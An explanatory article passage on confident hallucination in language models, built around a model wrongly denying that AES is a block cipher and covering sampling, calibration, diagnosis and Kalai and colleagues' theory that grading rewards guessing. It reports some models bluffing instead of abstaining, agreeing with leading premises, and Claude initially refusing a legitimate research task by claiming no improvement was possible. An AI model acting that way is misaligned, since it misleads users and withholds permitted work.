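# Confident Hallucination in Language Models: Why a Model Can Say AES Is Not a Block Cipher

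## How a language model answers, and what "confident" means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often answer factual questions correctly, but they sometimes give wrong answers in the same assured wording. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that hallucinations persist even in state-of-the-art models.

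Confident hallucination is easiest to study on a question with an undisputed answer. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a block cipher, an encryption algorithm that uses a key to transform fixed-size blocks of data. Suppose a model answers "No, AES is not a block cipher", or says that it is in one conversation and that it isn't in the next. The reader can't tell from the wording that the wrong answer is wrong. This is partly because of how a model produces words, and partly because "confident" can mean several different things.

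### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly one token each, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, show a German title of 12 words that splits into 27 tokens. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has score *u*ᵢ, its probability is

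*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

A token probability is the probability the model gives a token before the software picks one. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. The loop stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

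Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same model given the same preceding text always produces the same string. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding is rare in practice because its text is generic and repetitive. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that pure sampling picks them often enough to produce weird sentences.

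The usual compromise is a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. A value below 1 shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The textbook gives an example with four candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for". The likeliest, "all", has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10 its probability is 0.27, close to the 0.25 that each word would have if all four were equally likely.

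### An invented example: 70 per cent yes, 30 per cent no

Suppose a hypothetical model receives the question "Is AES a block cipher?" For the first token of its answer, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Under greedy decoding, the model always answers yes, which is correct, so a user can't discover the 0.3 probability of "no" by asking repeatedly. Under sampling at temperature 1, the model answers no three times in ten on average, and two people who ask separately get contradictory answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

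Lowering the temperature hides most of this variation. At 0.5 the chance of a no falls from 0.3 to 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.16, and at 0.1 it is roughly one in 4,800. The network is the same in every case, and only the rule for picking an answer changes. A low temperature favours the more probable answer, whether or not it is true. If the two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would deny that AES is a block cipher every time.

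In an unlucky draw, the software picks "No", to which the model gave a probability of 0.3. That token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. A denial normally follows "No" after a yes/no question, so the model gives each token of "AES is not a block cipher" a high probability. A model that gave "No" a probability of 0.99 would have produced the same sentence. The reader can't tell the difference because the software adds only the chosen token to the text, not its probability.

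Many current models generate reasoning before they answer. Chance can then affect the reasoning, and by the time the model reaches its final yes or no, that reasoning may have made one answer almost certain. A high probability on the final word is therefore weaker evidence of confidence than it looks.

### Base models and post-training

The 0.7 and the 0.3 would come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it continues text and does not reliably respond to requests. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request,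 to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

The remaining three stages make up post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning continues the next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and makes responses like the chosen ones more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model when a check shows that its answer, for example to a mathematics problem, is correct.

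The preference pairs train a model in how to answer as well as what to say. In one that the textbook adapts from a public dataset, the prompt is "What is malaria?" The chosen response gives a definition attributed to a public health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible for malaria, but training on it also makes a flat, informative sentence more probable and an admission of ignorance less probable. This effect may or may not extend to questions the model can't answer.

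### Three things called confidence

People who call a model confident may mean that it gave the tokens in its answer high probability, that it said it was confident, or that its tone was assertive. An answer can have one of these properties without the others.

Token probability can make the same answer from the same model look doubtful or fairly sure, depending on the formula. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways to get one number out of an answer, including the probability of a single token, the likelihood of the whole sequence, and a likelihood adjusted for length. Suppose that in the invented denial, which has eight tokens counting the comma, every token after "No" has a probability of 0.99. The first token alone gives 0.30, and multiplying all eight gives 0.28. The geometric mean, a common adjustment for length, gives 0.85, because the seven high-probability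 tokens outweigh the one that decides the answer.

A token probability also depends on how the answer is worded. A real model would spread its affirmative answers over "Yes", "Correct", "AES is" and so on, so a low probability for one of them need not mean doubt about the fact. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer in different tokens. They avoided the problem by giving the model lettered options and reading the probability of each letter.

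The interfaces to leading commercial models often withhold these numbers, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) notes. Outsiders can estimate them roughly by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. A hundred samples from the invented model at temperature 1 would contain about 70 yeses, but they would cost a hundred times as much as one.

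Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words or as a percentage, as in "I am 95% sure". A user can ask for it. But the model generates the "95" as tokens in the same loop as the rest of the answer, and no step in that loop looks up the earlier 0.3 and copies it in. Training may or may not have taught the network to produce percentages that match its accuracy. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), the main weakness of verbal reports is that they may reflect a communication style the model has learned rather than its actual state of knowledge.

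An assertive tone is wording without hedges, regardless of the token probability behind it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures it by having a language model score sentences from 0, for hesitant or non-committal language, to 1, for language that leaves no room for doubt. On that scale, "almost certain" ranks above "very good chance". "No, AES is not a block cipher" would score at or near 1, although it contains no statement about confidence and the reader infers that the model is confident.

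Readers do not all infer the same confidence from a hedged answer, and a hedge can suggest a fairly wide range. Terranova and colleagues showed hedged answers in seven languages to about ten native speakers per language and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that each wording suggested. Across English hedges from very weak to strong, the range ran on average from 39% to 61%. In Hindi it was wider, at 29 points. Japanese speakers assigned lower confidence to strong wording than speakers of the other languages did.

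The invented denial could therefore have a token probability of 0.3, a stated confidence of 95% and a tone of complete certainty, even if all three were measured correctly. The user of an ordinary chat window sees the tone, but sees the stated confidence only on request and generally never sees the token probability.

### Hallucination and its rival names

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Confidence in this sense is a matter of tone, so the "No" drawn at probability 0.3 is a hallucination even though the model gave "Yes" more than twice that probability. "I'm not sure, but maybe it isn't" would be an error but not a hallucination, because its stated uncertainty gives the reader a reason to check.

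Researchers have not settled on this usage. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so. Other definitions leave out confidence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that is observable to the user. This would include a summary that contradicts its source, however tentative the wording.

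Some people object to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception without an external stimulus, and a language model answering a question about ciphers is not perceiving anything. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a philosophical objection by Hicks and colleagues that the term misdescribes the failure, because a model is indifferent to truth rather than misperceiving it. The US standards agency NIST prefers "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. Its definition explicitly includes output that contradicts earlier statements in the same context, so it covers a model that both affirms and denies that AES is a block cipher in one conversation. Some commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten have also argued for "confabulation", and others for "bullshitting",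 as an undergraduate does when padding out an essay. Others would keep "hallucination" because a new name can look like an attempt to shed a bad reputation.

Another possible explanation is that the model is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Guessing fits this case well, but it fits less well when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

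Researchers use the term "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* identifies it by answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent when the question is repeated. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that cannot be corrected by rewording the prompt, changing the instructions or changing the sampling settings. If one of these changes does correct the error, they call it a semantic illusion. The invented AES model, with its seven yeses and three noes, would show the sign of confabulation under the first usage but could not be confabulating under the second.

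The second usage also has a weakness on yes/no questions. A model that answered ten rewordings of a question by coin toss would be right at least once about 999 times in 1,000, and would then count as having accessible knowledge.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so nobody can tell from one denial about AES whether the 0.3 behind it was calibrated.

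Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

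A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores can't help a user pick out the answers to distrust. Halving every score in the four-answer example changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.75. Discrimination is the property that matters to a user who wants a warning about the one wrong answer on AES.

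Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that declines 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right is correct on 75% of the questions it attempts and 60% of all questions. Abstaining can remove correct answers along with wrong ones. If the invented model abstained whenever its top token probability was below 0.8, it would avoid its three wrong answers in ten about AES but also lose the seven correct ones.

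## The AES example and what a single case can show

AES is a block cipher by definition. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines it as "a symmetric block cipher", where "symmetric" means that the same key encrypts and decrypts. NIST started looking for a new standard cipher in 1997, chose a design called Rijndael in 2000 and published the standard in November 2001. A 2023 update edited the text without changing the algorithm.

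### What the standard specifies

NIST defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, in which the key selects the permutation. A permutation is a one-to-one mapping of the set of possible blocks onto itself. If blocks were two bits long, there would be four of them, and one key might turn 00 into 10, 01 into 00, 10 into 11 and 11 into 01. No two blocks end up the same, so anyone with the key can reverse the mapping. AES does this with 128-bit blocks, of which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

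The standard covers three versions, AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, named for the length of their keys in bits. They encrypt a block in 10, 12 and 14 rounds respectively. The block is 128 bits long in all three, so AES-256 uses a 256-bit key to encrypt 128-bit blocks.

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns (except in the last round) and combines the result with material derived from the key. Every step is reversible, so decryption can undo the steps in reverse order. For example, the table turns the byte 53 (in hexadecimal) into ed, and the inverse table turns ed back into 53.

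Some of these details could change. Rijndael supports larger blocks than the standard allows, and NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026) mentions a proposal to standardise a variant with 256-bit blocks. The statement that AES has 128-bit blocks may therefore need qualifying one day, but AES would still be a block cipher because the new variant would be one too.

### Where the confusion could come from

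A block cipher handles exactly one block. Mouha and Dworkin (2023) explain in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* that messages of any other length require a mode of operation, a procedure that calls the block cipher repeatedly. They point out that even "direct" use of a block cipher amounts to using the simplest mode on a one-block message. So people rarely encounter AES without a mode, and some modes look nothing like a block cipher.

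Counter mode is the main source of the confusion. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation Methods and Techniques* (Dworkin, 2001) specifies it as one of five modes for keeping data confidential. In counter mode, AES encrypts a counter instead of the message. The counter goes up by one for each block, and the encrypted results form a long string of unpredictable bits called a keystream. The software then combines the keystream with the message using an operation called XOR, which flips a message bit wherever the keystream has a 1. The recipient generates the same keystream and flips the same bits back. A cipher that combines a message with a keystream is called a stream cipher, so AES in counter mode behaves like one.

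*Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specifies Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which encrypts in the same way and adds a check that nobody has altered the message. TLS 1.3, a protocol for securing web connections, supports GCM among other modes. Many people who use AES every day are therefore using it to make a keystream.

If one bit of an AES output block changes, decrypting that block with AES gives 16 bytes of garbage. In plain counter mode, changing one bit of the encrypted message changes only the same bit of the decrypted message. The digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding, so an attacker who knew where the amount was in an encrypted payment order could turn 100 into 900 without the key. Mouha and Dworkin write that many users expect a mode to share the properties of the block cipher inside it, and they mention numerous incorrect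 statements in online forums that a damaged ciphertext can't be recovered. Language models' training data probably includes some of those forums.

Accurate sources can also mislead. A comment in the source code of the programming language Go (2009) explains that counter mode "converts a block cipher into a stream cipher". This is true, but someone who half-remembers it may recall only that AES has something to do with stream ciphers. A hardware manual from the chipmaker Texas Instruments is more misleading, because its instructions for AES in counter mode include a step to "disable block cipher mode". The phrase refers to a setting on the chip, and AES still encrypts one block at a time.

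All this makes the error understandable, but it doesn't establish that any model made it for this reason. "No" is also a defensible answer to whether AES-GCM is a block cipher, because AES-GCM as a whole is an authenticated encryption scheme built on a block cipher, and it accepts messages of many lengths. A user who asked about AES-GCM and later described the question as being about AES would be reporting a mistake the model didn't make.

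### Four forms of the error

Nobody seems to have published a dated transcript in which a named model denies that AES is a block cipher. The wordings below are illustrations, though similar failures on other subjects have been documented.

The simplest form of confident hallucination is a flat denial, such as "No, AES is not a block cipher. It is a stream cipher." The answer is consistent and fluent, so a reader needs outside knowledge to catch the error. Mikhalev, Kopal and Esslinger report a similar case in *Evaluating GPT-4's Proficiency in Addressing Cryptography Examinations*. When they asked GPT-4 about a historical cipher in 2023, it confidently gave an entirely wrong explanation of how the cipher worked.

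An answer can also contradict itself: "AES is not a block cipher. It encrypts data in 128-bit blocks, using the key to select a reversible transformation." The second sentence is roughly NIST's definition of a block cipher. This can happen when the model happens to sample "No" and then continues with a description it has learned well. This form of error is the easiest to catch, because a reader who knows what a block cipher is can see that something is wrong without looking up AES. A model can also contradict itself over several turns. A course page from Loyola University Chicago's *Understanding the Limitations of ChatGPT* reproduces a session in which GPT-3.5 kept giving inconsistent answers to a question about the Java programming language, although the user repeatedly tried to steer it back.

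A model can also give one answer today and the opposite tomorrow. Each conversation looks fine by itself, so only someone who compares the two will notice. The programmer Simon Willison's blog includes an example from Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking information online. Google's AI mode usually handled a common piece of misinformation about a photograph correctly but occasionally presented it as true.

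Finally, a model may agree with both a claim and its negation. It agrees when asked "AES is a block cipher, right?", and agrees again when asked "AES isn't a block cipher, right?" in a fresh conversation. As in the previous form, the model contradicts itself, but because of the question's wording rather than chance. A bare "yes" to the negative question can mean "yes, it is" or "yes, you're right that it isn't", so a tester should ask for a full sentence. A later section describes much larger experiments with negated and reworded questions.

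### Three diagnoses

These forms are symptoms, and the same symptom can have different causes. It helps to separate three of them.

In an **unstable guess**, the model has no firm answer, and its output changes when someone repeats or rewords the question. An example is the invented model from the previous section, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3.

A **stable false belief** is a wrong answer that the model gives however the question is worded. "Belief" here means only that consistency. The model may be wrong about AES itself or about the term "block cipher", and in the second case it would be wrong about other ciphers too.

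**Overridden knowledge** is a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right in other contexts. Suppose the user writes, "My professor says AES is a stream cipher. So it isn't a block cipher, is it?" The model might agree that it isn't, even if it answers correctly when the question doesn't mention a professor.

The table lists follow-up questions and the answers expected under each diagnosis. These answers are predictions, not experimental results. Each question should go into a new conversation, because a model may repeat its earlier denial if that denial is still in the context.

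| Follow-up | Unstable guess | Stable false belief | Overridden knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message, word for word, ten times | A mixture of yes and no | Nearly always no | Mostly no |
| "Is AES a block cipher?" with no professor, ten times | A mixture of yes and no | Nearly always no | Nearly always yes |
| "Is AES a block cipher or a stream cipher?" | Varies | "Stream cipher" | "Block cipher" |
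| "How many bits does AES encrypt at a time?" | May be right or wrong | Often wrong, or right with an excuse | 128 |
| "Is Triple-DES a block cipher?" (it is) | May be right or wrong | "No" if the model misunderstands the term, "yes" if the mistake is only about AES | "Yes" |
| "What is the evidence for and against AES being a block cipher?" | May settle on either answer | Ends in a denial | Ends with the right answer |

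The last question follows a pattern that Caulfield calls a sorting prompt. In the example on Willison's weblog, the follow-up was a request for the evidence for and against a photograph being a real picture of Shirley Slade. The response began with the claim that there was compelling evidence on both sides and ended with the firm conclusion that the photograph was a fake. Asking for evidence lets the model produce relevant facts before it gives an answer, whereas with a yes/no question the answer tends to come first.

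Asking the model why it got the answer wrong is much less useful, because it generates its explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text. A plausible explanation, such as that it confused AES with counter mode, needn't describe what happened inside the network.

### Why one transcript can't settle it

Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that somebody shares a transcript containing the professor message and a denial, and that one of three models wrote it:

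- The guesser denies that AES is a block cipher 30% of the time, whatever the wording.
- The false believer denies it 99% of the time, whatever the wording.
- The overridden model denies it 90% of the time after the professor message but only 1% of the time otherwise.

The transcript has a probability of 0.30 under the guesser model and 0.99 and 0.90 under the other two. It is weak evidence against the guesser because it is only about three times less likely under that model. If guessers were ten times as common as false believers to begin with, a guesser would still be about three times as likely to have produced it. The transcript hardly distinguishes the other two models.

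Ten new runs with the same message help distinguish the guesser from the other two, because it would produce ten denials only about six times in a million. The false believer would do so 90% of the time and the overridden model 35% of the time, so those two remain hard to tell apart. To separate them, the tester also has to ask the question without mentioning the professor. In ten runs of that plain question, the overridden model would get all ten right about 90% of the time, and the false believer would almost never get more than one right.

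Even then, some cases are hard to classify. If a model's output denies the fact in 5% of runs, the model is unstable by the definition above, although most people would say that it knows the answer and sometimes makes a mistake. At a low sampling temperature, a near-even guess can also look like a settled false belief, and chat app users generally can't change the temperature to check.

A shared transcript may also leave out earlier messages, hidden instructions from the app's operator, or the exact model version. People post the answers that surprise them, so shared transcripts are not a random sample. If a model made this mistake once in 10,000 tries and a million people asked, there would be about 100 genuine denials to post, and a screenshot of one would look the same as a screenshot from a model that was wrong half the time.

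A single authentic transcript can show that a particular model gave the wrong answer in a confident tone at least once. Estimating how often this happens takes many questions and many runs, and finding out why takes controlled changes to the wording. Researchers have automated both, and a later section covers their methods.

### What models know about cryptography

Test results from the past three years suggest that strong models have little trouble with facts as basic as this one.

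Mikhalev and colleagues gave GPT-4, as available on 7 August 2023, three sets of questions from university courses. On 104 basic questions modelled on an oral exam, it earned 201 of 208 points, including 35 of 36 on modern symmetric ciphers, which include AES. It scored 80.5 out of 90 on a written exam from the University of Mannheim on which the best student had scored 76. On advanced exercises it got about 75%. It earned full marks on two about AES, estimating how long breaking AES-128 would take and judging the security of a simplified version. Many of its errors were in calculations, such as modular arithmetic, rather than in definitions.

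They also noted that GPT-4 rarely, if ever, admitted to not knowing an answer. This matters more here than the scores, because a student who gets 97% is more useful if they flag their doubtful answers. But the study provides little evidence about instability, because it graded GPT-4 like a student sitting an exam and did not measure how often the answers changed on another run.

The same limitation applies to a more recent benchmark. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptographic concepts. Most came from university exams and public practice sets, and experts rewrote all of them so that models couldn't rely on having memorised the originals. OpenAI's o3 scored 97.8%, with three errors, none of them on symmetric ciphers. The best of three human experts scored 94.1%, and the weakest model scored 84.4%. Wang and colleagues consider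 this part of the benchmark nearly saturated, and the models they tested are now well behind the state of the art.

Each model wrote out an analysis and then chose from options that included the correct answer, all in a single exchange. A high score under those conditions shows that a model can usually recognise the fact, but not that it would give the same answer to a leading question.

AICrypto includes a confident error with a different cause. The question asked for a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher based on multiplying large numbers, although the numbers here were small. GPT-4.1 worked step by step but computed 44² mod 187, the remainder when 1,936 is divided by 187, as 65 instead of 66. Its final result therefore matched none of the listed numbers, and it answered "None of the above", although the correct answer, 22, was among the options. This response alone doesn't establish any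 of the three diagnoses either. Someone would have to rerun the calculation to see whether the model got 65 again.

In *CryptoQA*, Elfares, Reisert and colleagues (2025) did test consistency, along with factual accuracy, mathematical reasoning and resistance to deliberately misleading questions. They ran 15 models on a dataset of over two million question-answer pairs drawn from academic sources, and report significant deficits, particularly on tasks that need formal reasoning and precise mathematical knowledge. Classifying AES needs neither, so these results are compatible with near-perfect scores on basic concepts.

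Models can also explain the point that causes the confusion. In LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, the article on AES in counter mode correctly describes how AES encrypts a counter and the result is XORed with the message.

By July 2026 a model was doing original research on AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened AES-128, with seven of the usual ten rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical and does not break the full cipher. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an outside commentary, calls it "a clever incremental result". In a message during the project, Claude described AES as "the most-studied block cipher in existence".

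The AES question is therefore more useful as an example of a kind of failure than as a test of what current models have learned. If a strong model today denied that AES is a block cipher, it would more likely be because something overrode the learned fact, or because sampling happened to produce a wrong answer, than because the model had never learned it. A small or old model, however, might never have learned it.

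Claude had the definition right but was still wrong about AES in the same project. According to Anthropic, it at first refused to engage with the task, claiming that the existing attacks could not be improved. The researchers told it to keep looking for something new, and about a week later it had the improved attack.

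## Why training and grading produce confident false answers

Kalai and colleagues argued that a language model would produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training data were true. They made the argument in the September 2025 preprint that compared models to bluffing students, and published a revised version in *Nature* in May 2026. Their theory consists of theorems about pretraining and an argument about how benchmarks grade models. It explains well why models invent birthdays, but it explains much less about why a model would deny that AES is a block cipher.

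### From generating to classifying

Suppose all plausible texts are either valid (the set V) or errors (the set E). For questions about one person's birthday, E contains the 364 wrong dates, and V contains the right date and answers such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contains only valid texts. Real training data also contains mistakes, which should raise error rates.

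The theory compares generating a text with an easier-looking task called Is-It-Valid, labeling a given text as valid or as an error. Half of the test texts come from the same distribution as the training data, so they are valid. The other half are drawn at random from E, the set of errors. Any language model can do this task because it gives every text a probability. The model labels a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise.

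The main theorem links the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid test texts that the model labels wrongly.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the texts with a model probability above 1/|E|, and add up their probabilities. δ is the gap between that total and the same texts' total probability in the training distribution.

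The proof treats the two possible labelling mistakes separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model generates the error at least twice as often as it appears there.

If the model labels valid texts as errors, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid texts account for very little of that total, so the rest has to go to errors.

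An invented case shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. That label is wrong only for the true date, but the true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Leaving out abstentions, there is one valid answer, and δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

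The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because δ, its measure of miscalibration, can be large. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated, because the training data contains real answers. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that avoids hallucination by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know".

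Pretraining pushes models away from such solutions. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ. Post-training does not necessarily keep δ small, and a later section covers how it affects calibration.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern, so seeing a million of them doesn't help predict the next person's. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first theorem about such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They used the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a tenth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a tenth of future sightings should be of new species. Likewise, the share of facts that appear only once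 in the training data indicates how many facts of that type are missing from it.

Their version left out prompts and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues added both. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and one way to write it. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm then produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

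Here *N* is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that contain the only answer to their question in the training set.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate leaves out the formula's smaller terms. When they are included, with 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and only about 8% for one million.

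The theorem also has an upper bound. A simple algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, and picks each option with equal probability when it answers an unseen question, is calibrated and has an error rate of roughly sr. Theory alone therefore couldn't give a much higher lower bound for facts of this kind.

### What the theorems imply about AES

The fact that AES is a block cipher appears in the standard, in textbooks and in a great deal of documentation. The singleton rate for facts like it is close to zero, so the rare-fact bound provides no information about them. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic facts, whose truth follows from a rule. The AES fact arguably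 meets both conditions, since it appears often and anyone who knows how AES works can infer it.

The general theorem doesn't help either, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The threshold 1/|E| is then 1, so no probability can exceed it and the model labels both answers as errors. It gets half the test wrong, and the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1 − 0 = 0.

For multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem. If there are *C* options,

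err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) · opt(G)

G is the set of all Is-It-Valid classifiers that someone could build from this type of model with any weights and any threshold. opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate in that set. With two answer options, the factor in front of opt(G) is 1, so the model's error rate is at least opt(G). If a type of model can't tell right answers from wrong ones whatever its weights, it will answer many questions wrong.

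One example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong at least half the time on average.

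Current models don't have this limitation with AES. OpenAI's o3 made no errors on symmetric ciphers in the AICrypto test described earlier, so a model of its type can get such questions right with some setting of its weights. For this question, opt(G) should therefore be about zero, and the theorem allows for a model that always answers it correctly.

The invented model that says yes with a probability of 0.7 and no with 0.3 shows how weak the theorem's lower bound can be. At any threshold from 0.3 to just below 0.7, the classifier built from the model labels "yes" valid and "no" an error, which is a perfect score. At any other threshold, it gets half the test wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove the theorem by averaging the classifier's error rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For this model the average is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3, exactly the model's error rate under sampling. But the theorem uses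 only the best classifier, which makes no errors here, so its lower bound on the model's error rate is zero.

The theory does have something to offer on AES, in the list of further causes that Kalai and colleagues discuss more informally:

- **A poor fit.** A type of model may be able to represent a fact although a particular model has learned it badly. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.
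- **Unusual questions.** The wording of a question may differ from anything common in the training data. A leading question about AES that mentions a professor could be such a case.
- **Errors in the training data.** Models can reproduce false claims from their training data, such as the forum posts about cipher modes mentioned earlier.

Most publications appear several times online, in CVs, catalogues and other papers' bibliographies, so the rare-fact bound doesn't predict that models will invent references. Models have often done so anyway. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. A small model might get the fact about AES wrong for the same reason, though the theorems don't predict this.

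Decrypting a message without the key is one AES task on which the theory predicts near-certain failure. If a calibrated base model can't break the cipher, almost any decryption it offers will be wrong. The preprint proves a general version of this for secure encryption.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where pretraining has left it guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this.

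Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So "I don't know" could still score lower than a confident false answer.

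On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place o4-mini above GPT-5-mini.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, so the scores can affect models even when they aren't part of training. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes this selection from cases in which benchmark questions are also used as training tasks. In those cases, the scoring rule changes the model's weights directly. For example, reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewards a number that matches the correct answer and never rewards declining to answer.

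### How large a penalty has to be

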